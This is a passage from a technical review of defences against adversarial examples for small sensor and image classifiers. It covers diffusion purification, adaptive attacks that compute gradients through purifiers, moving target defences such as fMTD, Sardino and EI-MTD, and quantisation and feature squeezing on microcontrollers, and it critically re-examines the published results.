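Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, applied purification to a classifier that separates malicious from harmless network traffic, using the standard datasets UNSW-NB15 and the older NSL-KDD. The inputs are features that describe network traffic, not raw sensor signals, so the study provides little evidence of how well a purifier preserves the shape of a signal over time.

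In the main FGSM test, the attack could change each feature by 0.03 and cut accuracy from 86% to 2%. Adding noise for 44 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps and then denoising for 44 raised accuracy to 78%. The same treatment lowered accuracy on clean data from 86% to 80%, a much larger loss than on the power grid. For an intrusion detector that handles mostly clean traffic, six extra errors per hundred clean records could outweigh the protection.

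The table gives the best accuracy after purification, in per cent, for each attack. JSMA changes the features that most influence the label.

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 73.9 |
| NSL-KDD | 78.4 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 79.8 | 75.8 |

These figures are optimistic because Merzouk and colleagues defined the best step as the one with the highest accuracy on attacked data. On UNSW-NB15, the best step was 17 for C&W but around 46 for FGSM. A deployed system would have to use the same step for both.

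The researchers also suggest matching the total noise variance to the size of the attacker's changes, since the best variance was close to 0.03 and the attack was the same size. The match is probably a coincidence. Variance is a squared quantity, so multiplying every feature by 10 would multiply the attack size by 10 but the variance by 100, so the two would no longer match. In their 1,000-step tests, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.18, five to six times the size of the attack.

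The paper's best result also contradicts the rule. When every step added the same small amount of noise, accuracy on UNSW-NB15 reached 81% after 43 steps, when the total noise variance was only 0.004. More noise helped against larger attacks, but an engineer would still have to tune the amount on the device's own data.

As in the power-grid study, the attacks were designed without taking the purifier into account. Merzouk and colleagues mention newer attacks that target purifiers but leave them to future work.

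### Counting the network runs

A purifier with s denoising steps adds s runs of a second network to each decision. If one of those runs costs r times as much as a forward pass of the classifier, the total cost in forward passes is

1 + s · r.

The intrusion-detection classifier has five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 units, with about 1.3 million weights connecting them. The denoiser has ten layers of 960 units and about 8.3 million weights, so r is roughly 6.3. With 44 steps, a purified decision takes as much computation as 279 ordinary ones. The example watch, which takes 10 ms per forward pass, would need 2.8 seconds per decision.

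Memory grows with the size of the denoiser but not with the number of steps, because the device reuses the same weights at each step. At four bytes per weight, the classifier's hidden connections take about 5 MB and the denoiser's about 33 MB. A phone has room for both, but most microcontrollers do not.

Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics card. Classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without purification and 10.56 seconds with 100 denoising steps, about 190 times as long. They describe the method as unsuitable for real-time tasks. These timings imply that one denoising step takes about 1.9 times as long as one classification (r ≈ 1.9).

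Using fewer steps saves almost all of this time. At the V100's 0.105 seconds per step, DiffPure would take an estimated 0.58 seconds with five steps and 0.16 seconds with one step, which is about three times as long as the classifier alone. On the watch, a purifier with the same r and three steps would take 67 ms per decision and keep the processor busy for about 1.6 hours a day.

An engineer can reduce the number of diffusion steps in two ways. The power-grid purifier keeps its trained network and takes fewer, larger steps. Distillation trains a new network to reproduce the result of many steps in one run, which requires more training but less computation on the device. The distilled network still needs its own memory and may be as large as the original.

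Using fewer, larger denoising steps reduces robustness somewhat. When Lee and Kim varied the number of steps while keeping the amount of noise fixed, more steps generally gave higher robust accuracy. A one-step purifier therefore needs its own robustness test, since results for the slower multi-step version may not carry over.

### Attacks through the whole purifier

DiffPure initially seemed to withstand adaptive attacks. Nie and colleagues measured 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker ignored the purifier and 70.6% when the attacker took it into account, which was better than the best adversarially trained models in their comparison.

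Computing the gradient was the weak point, because following it through 100 runs of a large network normally means storing the intermediate values of every run, which takes too much memory. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which avoids this storage by solving a second equation backwards, but in practice the method's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Papers on other purifiers approximated the gradient with BPDA.

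Lee and Kim instead built a shorter purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. The attacker computes exact gradients through this substitute and uses them against the full purifier. Lee and Kim combined this method with PGD and averaged the gradients over 20 noise draws, as in expectation over transformation. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with an attack budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

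| Purifier | Under BPDA | Under direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5 | 46.8 |
| GDMP, which steers denoising towards the original input | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| ADP, a score-based purifier | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO, which predicts clean colours without diffusion | 47.2 | 0.0 |

DiffPure scored 74.4% under the adjoint method, so more accurate gradients alone lowered its score by almost 28 points. The ADP result agrees with Croce and colleagues' re-test of score-based purification. An adversarially trained network the same size as DiffPure's classifier scored 66.0% under PGD and needs no purifier.

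Weak tests can also lead designers to choose the wrong settings. Lee and Kim tried GDMP without steering and with two kinds of steering. Under BPDA, all three versions scored between 74.0% and 75.6%. Steering also improved clean accuracy, so it seemed to have no downside. Under direct gradients, the version without steering scored 38.4%, while the steered versions scored only 24.1% and 6.9%.

Croce and colleagues found in their re-tests that adding a purifier to an already robust model can make it worse. One adversarially trained classifier scored 69.0% alone, 58.2% with a purifier that used 100 noising steps, and 53.0% with one that used 200. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped, but they tested it with the weaker adjoint attack.

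Lee and Kim also designed a better purifier. It cleans each image eight times, starting with small amounts of noise, and averages ten such runs. It scored 55.8% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it scored 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained model in their comparison, although the ImageNet attack used only 20 PGD steps instead of 200. Each run takes hundreds of denoising steps, far more than a small device could handle.

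*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) avoids the memory limit in another way. It saves only the noisy image at each step and repeats one step at a time to compute its gradient, so memory use hardly grows with the number of steps. Besides raising the classifier's loss, the attack pushes the images produced during denoising away from those at the same noise level during noising. This gives the attacker a useful gradient at many steps where the classifier's gradient alone might weaken. Compared with earlier attacks, it lowered robust accuracy by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 on ImageNet.

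Both purifiers and the tests used to evaluate them have improved since then. *TARO* (2026) cleans an image by optimising it against denoisers at several noise levels, and reports higher robustness than earlier diffusion purifiers under adaptive l∞ attacks. It also warns that computing gradients incorrectly through such an optimisation can severely inflate robustness figures.

### What an adaptive test would involve for sensor data

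No one seems to have tested a purifier for sensor time series against an attack computed through the whole purification process. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that diffusion purification has also been applied to audio, but those results wouldn't show how well it protects grid monitors or wearables.

The power-grid purifier kept accuracy under oblivious attack close to clean accuracy, as DiffPure did before its adaptive tests. DiffPure then lost almost half of its robust accuracy when attacks used direct gradients, and there is no obvious reason to expect the power-grid purifier to do better.

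Its speed also makes it easier to attack. An attacker needs to compute gradients through only three runs of the denoiser and one of the classifier. For comparison, Lee and Kim could fit up to 20 denoising steps of their image model into 40 GB of memory. A graphics card could easily average the gradient over 20 noise draws at each of 100 attack steps, which would take 100 × 20 × 4 = 8,000 network runs per window, plus the gradient computations.

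The purifier also has little randomness to slow an attacker down, because it draws noise once and then denoises deterministically. In Nie and colleagues' tests, switching DiffPure from random to deterministic denoising cut robust accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%. Part of that gap probably arose because the adjoint attack handled randomness poorly, since Lee and Kim found a much smaller gap with better gradients. With 100 noising steps, robust accuracy was 44.8% for random denoising and 37.2% for deterministic denoising, and with 200 steps the two were about equal.

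A realistic test should also limit the attacker. Cheng, Yu and Follum (2025), in *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability*, allow an attack to change the signal-to-noise ratio by at most 1 decibel. This ratio naturally varied with a standard deviation of 1.6 decibels over two years of PMU data, so an operator would be unlikely to notice such a change. They also found that attacks transfer less well between grid classifiers than between image classifiers. In one pairing, DeepFool examples made for one network fooled the other 34% of the time, compared with over 60% in some image studies.

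The attacks on the purifier could alter all 41 PMUs. A more realistic attacker might control three or four and make larger changes to each. That might help the purifier, because the other PMUs would still show what was happening on the grid. But the purifier's noise, with a standard deviation of 0.08, suits small changes spread over the whole window and could leave a large change on a few channels almost intact.

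## Moving target defence: replacing the models on the device

Manufacturers usually install the same classifier, and the same purifier if there is one, in every unit of a product. An attacker can buy one unit, extract its networks from memory, and spend weeks preparing adversarial inputs that should work on all the others. Moving target defence is meant to make that copy useless. Each device makes its own slightly different models after it leaves the factory and replaces them from time to time. A copy taken from one device then differs from the models on other devices and, after the next replacement, from those on the original device too.

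*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) introduces fMTD, a moving target defence for cameras in cars. Two later systems, Sardino and EI-MTD, renew or switch models in other ways. Researchers tested all three only on images, not on sensor time series. fMTD is also only loosely an inference-time defence, because the device trains new copies of its factory model, though it leaves the original unchanged.

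### How a device forks its model

fMTD calls the new copies forks and makes them as follows.

1. Copy the factory model and add random noise to every weight. For a weight matrix M, the noise is uniform between w · min(M) and w · max(M). With w = 0.2 and weights from −0.5 to 0.4, it lies between −0.1 and 0.08.
2. Retrain the noisy copy on training data stored on the device, until validation accuracy stops improving for five epochs (passes through the data).
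3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are N forks, normally 20.

To classify an input, the device runs the forks and compares their labels. If too few agree, it reports an attack. It then outputs the most common label or asks a person to decide.

Starting from a noisy copy saves training time. At w = 0.2, a fork needed 12 or 13 epochs, while a network trained from scratch needed 22 to 44. Making 20 forks of a road-sign classifier took about 45 minutes on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a 280-gram board with its own graphics processor. At the board's 30-watt setting, this would use up to 22.5 watt-hours, enough to charge a 1 watt-hour watch battery about 22 times. Song and colleagues suggest that an electric car could make the forks while charging overnight.

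### What disagreement between forks reveals

The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German road signs in 43 classes (GTSRB). The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the factory model every time. The same altered images fooled a separately trained network of the same design only 7% of the time on digits and road signs, and 17% on photographs. The wrong answers also tended to be spread across several labels, so the networks' outputs differed.

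Three forks flagged about half the attacks, and 20 forks flagged more than 90%. With the best noise settings, the majority label was correct for 98% of attacks on photographs and road signs. Accuracy on clean road-sign images stayed at about 97%.

The 98% figure warrants some caution because the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 started from only ten clean images, one per class. The factory model also labels just 80% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so robust accuracy over the whole test set must be well below 98%.

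More disagreement between models isn't always better. Twenty networks trained from scratch disagreed on only 51% of the inputs crafted to attack the factory model, and nearly all the other inputs fooled none of them. Forks are more similar to the factory model, so more of these attacks fool some of them and cause disagreement.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Requiring all 20 forks to agree flagged more than 20% of clean photographs, and requiring 60% agreement still flagged 5–10%. On road signs, the defence rate was nearly 100% at a false rejection rate of 4%, provided a person labelled every flagged sign correctly. Accelerometer traces are too hard to label by eye, so a wearable would have to use the majority label or discard the window.

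### Running the forks one after another

Running all 20 forks at once on the Jetson was only 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast as running them in sequence, because they compete for the same processor. Running them in sequence lets the device stop early. It runs three randomly chosen forks, stops if enough of them agree, and otherwise adds one fork at a time.

When the device required only a bare majority to agree, it used 3.08 forks on average and took about 20% as long as running all 20 in parallel. When it required full agreement, it used 8.37 forks and took about half as long as running all 20. On road signs, stopping early lowered clean accuracy by about 0.1 points, and lowered the defence rate by 2.2 points at a false rejection rate of 4%.

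When full agreement is required, the device accepts an input if the first three forks agree. If they disagree, full agreement is already impossible, and the device runs the other 17 only to choose a label. The published averages fit this explanation, since 68% of inputs needed three forks and 0.68 × 3 + 0.32 × 20 ≈ 8.4. A device that discards suspicious windows instead of labelling them could always stop after three passes.

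If each pass takes 10 ms, the example watch would compute for about 44 minutes a day with 3.08 forks per decision, and for about two hours with 8.37. It would also have to store all 20 forks. The road-sign network has at least 1.1 million weights, so 20 forks of it would take about 90 MB at four bytes per weight.

### Sardino: new networks for every frame

*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) replaces retraining with a hypernetwork, a network that takes random numbers and outputs the weights of a complete classifier. The manufacturer trains the hypernetwork to produce accurate and varied classifiers, in competition with another network that produces attacks. The device can then generate new models from new random numbers, without any training data.

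On the same Jetson board, the generator made 100 road-sign classifiers in about 10 ms. Song and colleagues report that this is 1.35 million times faster per network than fMTD. Part of the speed-up comes from using a smaller classifier, with two convolutional layers instead of four, but it would be very large even without that change. Individual networks were 94.6% to 96.9% accurate, compared with 96.6% for a normally trained network. A vote among 100 of them was about half a percentage point more accurate than the normally trained network.

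Renewing the networks this fast leaves no time to check them. Testing an ensemble of 100 on 4,410 labelled images took 7.2 seconds, so a device that checks its networks can renew them every few seconds but not for every frame. In a car on public roads in Singapore, Sardino adjusted the number of networks to the time available and averaged 33.0 to 50.5 ms per frame, close to its targets. The road tests measured speed and did not include attacks.

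The generator may be too large for a small device. Its last layers appear to need 64 weights for every classifier weight they produce. A sensor classifier with 50,000 weights takes up 200 kB, but its generator would need about 13 MB, which fits on a phone but not on most microcontrollers.

### EI-MTD: choosing among models on several devices

*EI-MTD* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2020) spreads the models over several devices. A cloud server trains a large, robust network and distils it into six small ones, which learn from its outputs. A penalty discourages the small networks from having similar gradients, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. Each small network runs on its own Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A PC acting as the edge server receives every image and picks a Pi at random to classify it, with probabilities chosen to limit the damage from the attacker's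 best response.

In tests on ImageNet photographs, the system mislabelled 58.9% of images under the strongest attack, compared with 71.3% for one of its networks alone. The gain comes from attacks transferring less well between different types of architecture. Under PGD, the target's error rate was 69–81% when the attacker's proxy model had the same type of architecture as the target, and 43–61% when it did not. Combining these results with the published selection probabilities gives the system an accuracy of about 41% against the attacker's best proxy, while a fixed model's accuracy falls to 19–31%. The networks also mislabel 31–38% of clean images, so the attack does not cause many of these errors.

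Each decision needs only one forward pass, but also radio messages to the server and the chosen Pi. Qian and colleagues report no timings for either. EI-MTD never renews its six models, so an attacker who copies them all has copies that stay up to date.

### Do attacks transfer poorly enough?

Voting among forks works only if most of them resist an attack prepared on another model. Suppose an attack fools each fork independently with probability q, and every fooled fork gives the same wrong label.

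| Chance of fooling one fork (q) | Three forks all wrong | More than half of 20 forks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 75% | 42% | 98.6% |

The 17% is fMTD's figure for photographs, and the 75% is the higher of the two transfer rates in Belkhouja's sensor tests. At a 75% transfer rate, a vote makes matters worse. Checking that all 20 forks agree would still catch nearly every attack, but the faster three-fork check would accept 42% of attacks.

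Real forks are not independent, because they all start from the same weights. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) warn that attacks usually transfer well between models made from one base. In *Morphence-2.0*, another moving target defence for images, they therefore retrain each model on images transformed in a different way, and train some of the models on adversarial examples.

fMTD's tests also used the attack setting that transfers worst. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a parameter κ that controls how confident the model must be in its wrong answer, and Song and colleagues set it to zero to keep the changes invisible. Larger values distorted the image more but fooled new models more often. Invisibility matters much less for an accelerometer trace than for a road sign.

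### Attackers who know how the models are made

The three systems assume different attackers.

| System | What the attacker has | Model used to compute the attack | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMTD | Factory model, training data and forking method | Factory model | 45 minutes for 20 models |
| Sardino | Training data, or the generator itself | Proxy network, or a proxy ensemble from the generator | 10 ms for 100 models, plus 7.2 s if tested |
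| EI-MTD | Answers to queries | Five proxy networks | None |

fMTD's attacker is powerful on paper but makes little use of that power in the tests. Someone with the factory model, the training data and the forking method could make their own forks θ₁, …, θₘ and look for a change that works on all of them:

maximise (1/m) Σᵢ L(F(X + δ; θᵢ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This attack is expectation over transformation applied to model weights. It needs no stolen forks, so it stays current through renewals until the manufacturer changes the factory model or the forking method. Making 20 forks would take the attacker at most 45 minutes on the same board.

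Sardino's tests came closer to this. When the attacker had the exact ensemble in use, attacks succeeded 52% of the time at a false rejection rate of 1.1%, and 37% of the time at a rate of 5.2%. The defence did much better when the attacker had only the generator and used it to make a proxy ensemble to attack, so keeping the current models secret helps. But Song and colleagues don't report drawing new networks at every step of the attack, which would make it work better on unseen models.

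An attacker with only the training data had less success. At a false rejection rate of about 2%, Sardino stopped 96.3% of FGSM attacks, 97.5% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, 91.5% of universal perturbations and 88.2% of adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that work on many images. The last two figures overstate Sardino's effect, because the same attacks fooled an undefended proxy only 45% and 33% of the time. For patches, Sardino cut the success rate from about 33% to 12%. These figures also assume that a person corrects every flagged image.

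None of the three papers measured how long it takes to steal a model, so the claim that renewal is faster than theft remains untested. Song and colleagues argue in the fMTD paper that stealing the forks requires physical access, and that an attacker who had it would do something more direct. That argument is reasonable for a car, but less so for a fitness band whose wearer wants to fake exercise for an insurance discount.

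An attacker can also copy a model by querying it. Morphence-2.0 limits this by retiring each set of models after a fixed number of queries. That number must be at least as large as the number of queries the system answers while it builds the next set. A watch that outputs one label per second and builds a new set only while charging overnight would answer up to 86,400 queries with each set, which may be enough to train a good proxy.

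### Versions for power grids and forecasting

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) applies this defence to a model that detects falsified grid measurements. The data are simulated, and each input is a single snapshot rather than a window. Ten models vote, and some are trained on adversarial examples.

On the smallest grid, the best version caught 94.2% of attacks and took 64 minutes to build. Chen and colleagues consider it sufficient to renew it every few hours. Voting took four to nine times as long as running one network, but at most 0.13 ms. Detection rose above 99% when the operator also made small changes to the electrical properties of the transmission lines, which altered the relationship the attacker had learned between measurements.

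The comparison with fixed defences is uneven. An adversarially trained network caught no attacks, but its attackers had direct access to it, while the ten models faced attacks computed on the older base model. The gap therefore shows the value of keeping the models secret, and gives little evidence of how they would perform if the attacker had them.

Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *MorphStrata*, tested a version on real weather, electricity demand and household appliance use data. They made copies of a forecasting model, added noise to either all the weights or only selected layers, retrained the copies on adversarial examples, and averaged the forecasts of a random selection of them. The table gives forecast error (root mean squared error on scaled data) at the largest budget, 0.5 on readings scaled from 0 to 1.

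| Data and attack | Undefended | Noise in all layers | Noise in selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, FGSM | 0.159 | 0.072 | 0.303 |
| Weather, PGD | 0.434 | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| Electricity demand, PGD | 0.396 | 0.217 | 0.220 |
| Appliance use, PGD | 3.865 | 0.083 | 0.079 |

Both versions usually reduced the error greatly, although noise in selected layers nearly doubled it on weather data under FGSM. The gains may have little to do with moving targets, because every copy was trained on adversarial examples but the undefended model was not. The study did not test an adversarially trained model on its own for comparison.

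The appliance result is also suspicious. With noise in selected layers, the error barely changed as the PGD budget rose from 0.1 to 0.5, although a change of 0.5 can erase most of the information in a reading. Either the attack was weak or the retrained models hardly used their inputs.

On a server graphics card, making the copies took 6 to 91 times as long as training the original model. Bhardwaj and colleagues never renew the copies and leave adaptive attacks to future work.

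### What would change on a wearable

Sensor classifiers are small enough for phones to store many forks. Twenty forks of a 50,000-weight network take about 4 MB, and three would fit in 600 kB and still allow the quick agreement check.

Retraining is harder. A training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and about two for the gradients. With 5,000 labelled windows and 12 epochs, the example watch would need 30 minutes per fork, or 10 hours for 20 forks. Three forks would take an hour and a half, which is feasible while the watch charges. But few owners have 5,000 labelled windows, and a manufacturer may be unable to put patients' data on every device.

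EI-MTD's small networks learned entirely from the large network's outputs. A watch could get around the missing labels in the same way, by retraining its forks on the wearer's unlabelled windows with the factory model's outputs as labels. The forks would also learn the factory model's mistakes, and an attacker could slip altered windows into the training data. Retraining would still require access to the model's weights, which rules it out for sealed models and for paid services such as TimeGPT.

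A simpler option, which Song and colleagues mention in the fMTD paper, is for the manufacturer to make different models for each unit before sale. They regard this as a weak form of moving target defence because the models then stay fixed. It would still stop an attacker from using one extracted copy as an exact match for every unit, and it needs no training on the device. Its protection depends on how well attacks transfer between the units' models, which the manufacturer could measure before shipping.

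## Quantisation and input filtering on microcontrollers

The smallest sensors don't have enough memory for a second network, let alone 20 forks. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) studies attacks and defences for microcontrollers, which are cheap single-core chips that cannot run an operating system such as Linux. The test board, an STM NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, has 512 kB of storage and 256 kB of working memory. To fit a neural network into that space, engineers usually store its numbers as 8-bit or 16-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This step, called quantisation, shrinks a network of 50,000 weights from 200 kB to 50 kB at 8 bits. It also rounds the input, so it might remove small attacks without extra computation.

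### How rounding treats a small change

A quantised model converts each reading x to an integer,

q = round(x / s) + z,

where s is the step size and z is the integer that stands for zero. The model then treats the reading as s(q − z).

Suppose the quantisation step s is 0.02 and an accelerometer reading is 0.505. Dividing by 0.02 gives 25.25, which rounds to 25, so the model receives 0.50. If an attacker adds 0.004 to the reading, the result is 25.45, which still rounds to 25, so rounding removes the change. If the attacker adds 0.006, the result is 25.55, which rounds to 26, and the model receives 0.52. Rounding has then turned a change of 0.006 into one of 0.02.

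Quantisation removes a small perturbation from some readings and enlarges it in others, so the average change over a whole window stays roughly the same. Suppose an attacker adds 0.005 to all 600 readings of a WISDM window, and the quantisation step is 0.02. If the clean readings are spread evenly within the steps, about a quarter of the quantised readings rise by 0.02 and the rest do not change. The average change is still 0.005, but the l2 distance doubles from 0.12 to 0.24.

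Photographs are a special case because their clean colour values already fall on 256 levels. If the model's steps match those levels, every clean value sits in the middle of a step, and rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. Motion sensors often produce 12-bit or 16-bit readings, which are much finer than an 8-bit model's steps, so rounding is not guaranteed to remove small changes to them.

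### Quantisation on its own

Costa and Pinto tested three image models. One sorts the small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, one detects whether a person is in view (the Visual Wake Words dataset), and one recognises coffee plant diseases. Quantising the models to 8 bits lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

Costa and Pinto ran ten attacks. Six were white-box attacks, which need gradients, so the researchers computed them on the full-precision version of each model and transferred the results to the integer version. They also ran the other four directly on the integer models. ZOO and Square Attack use the model's probabilities, while Boundary Attack and GeoDA use only its labels. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for eight of the tests.

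| Attack | Full-precision model | 8-bit model, attacked directly | 8-bit model, attack transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 87.5 | – |
| DeepFool | 6.6 | – | 78.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, l∞ version | 0.0 | – | 5.6 |
| AutoAttack | 7.1 | – | 9.8 |
| ZOO | 24.7 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
| Square Attack, l2 version | 47.3 | 67.8 | 56.3 |
| Square Attack, l∞ version | 6.1 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
| Boundary Attack | 7.7 | 6.5 | 69.7 |
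| GeoDA | 11.0 | 13.0 | 66.2 |

The size of the changes to the image explains much of the difference between DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool's changes averaged about a quarter of a colour level, so rounding probably erased most of them. The Carlini–Wagner changes averaged just over one level and survived. Rounding the input can explain only part of the difference, because the 16-bit model, whose steps are far finer, still classified 46.1% of the DeepFool images correctly. DeepFool also stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image barely across the decision boundary, so a slight shift in that boundary can undo the attack.

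*TinyML Security* (2024), a survey, cites these experiments as evidence that 8-bit models resist ZOO, Square Attack, Boundary Attack and GeoDA better than full-precision models do. On CIFAR-10, this is true only for ZOO and Square Attack. Under direct attack by Boundary Attack and GeoDA, the 8-bit and full-precision models had almost the same accuracy. The survey also calls quantisation a weak defence, based on earlier work in which 1- to 4-bit models did about as well under attack as 32-bit models.

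Costa and Pinto also found that Boundary Attack made changes about seven times larger on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, with an l2 distance of 1.38 instead of 0.19. They conclude that quantisation moves inputs further from the decision boundary. That may be partly true, but Boundary Attack starts with a large change and shrinks it by a random walk. The attack was limited to 500 iterations on both models, and it could have shrunk the change less on the quantised model because that model's output changes in steps.

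### Why integer models can look robust

ZOO left the 8-bit model's accuracy at exactly 87.5%, the same as without an attack, and the recorded distortion was zero. The attack had found nothing to change. ZOO estimates the gradient by nudging one input value at a time:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / (2h),

where f is the model's output, h is a small number and eᵢ picks out value i. If h is too small to move the value into another step, both outputs are identical and the estimate is zero. If the nudge does cross a step, the output jumps, and dividing by a tiny h gives a huge number. Costa and Pinto estimated gradients for the CIFAR-10 models in a similar way and found that 70% of the entries were zero at full precision and 88% at 8 bits.

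This is the obfuscated-gradient problem. One warning sign is that adversarial images computed with ZOO on the full-precision model cut the 8-bit model's accuracy to 39.6%, although attacking the 8-bit model directly had no effect.

Rounding activations, the values that pass between layers, causes most of the trouble. Rounding only the weights gives a slightly different network that still responds smoothly to its input. Costa and Pinto cite earlier work that found exploding and vanishing gradients when activations were quantised, but not when only the weights were.

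They ran no white-box attack directly on an integer model, arguing that the usual approximations don't apply to TensorFlow Lite Micro, the software that runs these models. The number of bits after the decimal point varies within each layer, which makes it impossible to compute an exact gradient. But an attacker who has extracted the integers and their step sizes should be able to simulate the model on a PC and attack it with backward pass differentiable approximation.

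Their other explanation for poor transfer is that quantisation changes the gradient's direction. For CIFAR-10, they measured a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the full-precision and 16-bit models, meaning the gradients are at right angles. This is hard to believe, because the two models differ by tiny rounding errors and 0.1 points of accuracy, and PGD examples from one worked equally well on the other at every size tested. The measurement required a conversion back to full precision, which may have introduced an error.

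### An attack that avoids the integer model's gradients

In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests applied attacks designed for full-precision models to quantised ones and mistook the attacks' failure for robustness. Using CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, they tested an attacker who has temporary physical access to a device and sees only its output labels. The attacker trains a full-precision proxy on those labels and uses it to generate FGSM and PGD adversarial examples. The proxies agreed with their targets on 79% to 84% of images.

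With a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, the best attack cut the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. On Visual Wake Words, accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 73.4%. The researchers suggest that the Visual Wake Words model is harder to fool because it has just two classes.

Their method reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount on full-precision models as on quantised ones, although they describe the weakness as specific to quantised hardware. Full-precision accuracy fell from 84.8% to 40.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.5% to 74.4% on Visual Wake Words, so quantisation neither caused the weakness nor protected against it. They base their argument for a hardware-specific effect on rival attacks that do far better against full-precision models. However, they copied those figures from Costa and Pinto, whose l∞ Square Attack, for example, had about half the budget of their own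 attack. The comparison also omits Costa and Pinto's transferred attacks, which had already cut the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to below 10%.

The study still weakens two conclusions from 2024. Costa and Pinto report that attacks transfer poorly from full-precision to integer models, but Huckelberry and colleagues found almost no difference at a budget of 8 colour levels. Poor transfer therefore seems specific to very small changes and to attacks that barely cross the decision boundary. Costa and Pinto's attacker also had the original full-precision model, but a proxy trained on labels is enough to do serious damage. A manufacturer therefore gains little by keeping the original secret if the device answers unlimited queries.

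The study also reports query times on three real boards. The total for 50,000 queries works out to about 0.24 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on the slowest board (NUCLEO-F401RE), 0.13 seconds on the next (NUCLEO-G474RE) and 0.04 seconds on the fastest (NUCLEO-H743ZI2), where the camera's limit of 30 frames a second was the bottleneck. At 0.24 seconds per pass, a device that produces one label per second has time for four passes. A vote that needs 31 passes, like DEED's, would take over seven seconds. Networks for motion data are often smaller than these image models, but time would still be tight.

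### Filtering the input

A filter needs no extra forward pass if the device classifies only the filtered input. Costa and Pinto tested two image filters against attacks computed on the undefended models. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths neighbouring pixels. PixelDefend rebuilds the image with a generative network trained on clean data.

The table gives the accuracy of the 8-bit models in per cent. The first three attacks were transferred from the full-precision model, and the last two were run directly on the integer model.

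| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | Feature squeezing | PixelDefend | Coffee, no defence | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| DeepFool | 78.4 | 81.1 | 83.2 | 40.6 | 63.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, l∞ version | 5.6 | 71.4 | 58.6 | 3.3 | 15.2 |
| AutoAttack | 9.8 | 70.6 | 55.2 | 9.5 | 14.4 |
| Boundary Attack | 6.5 | 82.5 | 74.0 | 1.0 | 75.5 |
| GeoDA | 13.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 4.5 | 50.0 |

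Feature squeezing restored most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and usually beat PixelDefend, but it hardly helped against Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack on the coffee images. Costa and Pinto attribute this to the larger perturbations on the coffee images, since smoothing works badly when most of a pixel's neighbours are also distorted. AutoAttack's perturbation budget was about one colour level on CIFAR-10 and just over two on the coffee images.

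The size of the change can't be the only factor in whether feature squeezing recovers an image. On the coffee images, Boundary Attack's changes were about nine times as large in l2 distance as AutoAttack's, yet feature squeezing recovered far more of the Boundary Attack images. Costa and Pinto suggest that Boundary Attack, which works without gradients, makes much of its change to unimportant pixels. Its images also end up very close to the decision boundary, so even a slight blur can push them back across it.

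Even the "large" AutoAttack budget was about two colour levels, compared with the eight common in robustness tests, so the good results on CIFAR-10 apply to very small perturbations. The Visual Wake Words results are harder to use because feature squeezing raised clean accuracy from 91.0% to 96.6%, and the defended model's accuracy under every attack was higher than the undefended model's clean accuracy. Smoothing an image rarely helps a trained model that much, and the paper doesn't explain the gain.

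None of the attackers took the filters into account. Costa and Pinto did not compute new attacks on the defended models because filters are known to mask gradients, but gradient masking is a reason to use a stronger attack.

Costa and Pinto gave adversarial training a harder test by computing the transferred attacks on the retrained full-precision network. After quantisation to 8 bits, the retrained network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.2% on CIFAR-10 and 76.9% on the coffee images, compared with 14.4% for feature squeezing on the coffee images. Costa and Pinto recommend adversarial training over filtering for microcontrollers, but owners who cannot retrain the model cannot use it.

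Only feature squeezing would fit on the device. PixelDefend's network has more than 2 million parameters, which take up at least 2 MB at 8 bits each, four times the test board's storage. Costa and Pinto consider feature squeezing practical on chips with hardware for signal processing or decimal arithmetic, and expect its overhead to be insignificant, but they measured neither its running time nor its memory use. Squeezing a window of 600 sensor readings by replacing each with the median of itself and its two neighbours needs about 1,800 comparisons, which should take well under a millisecond on a 100 MHz chip.

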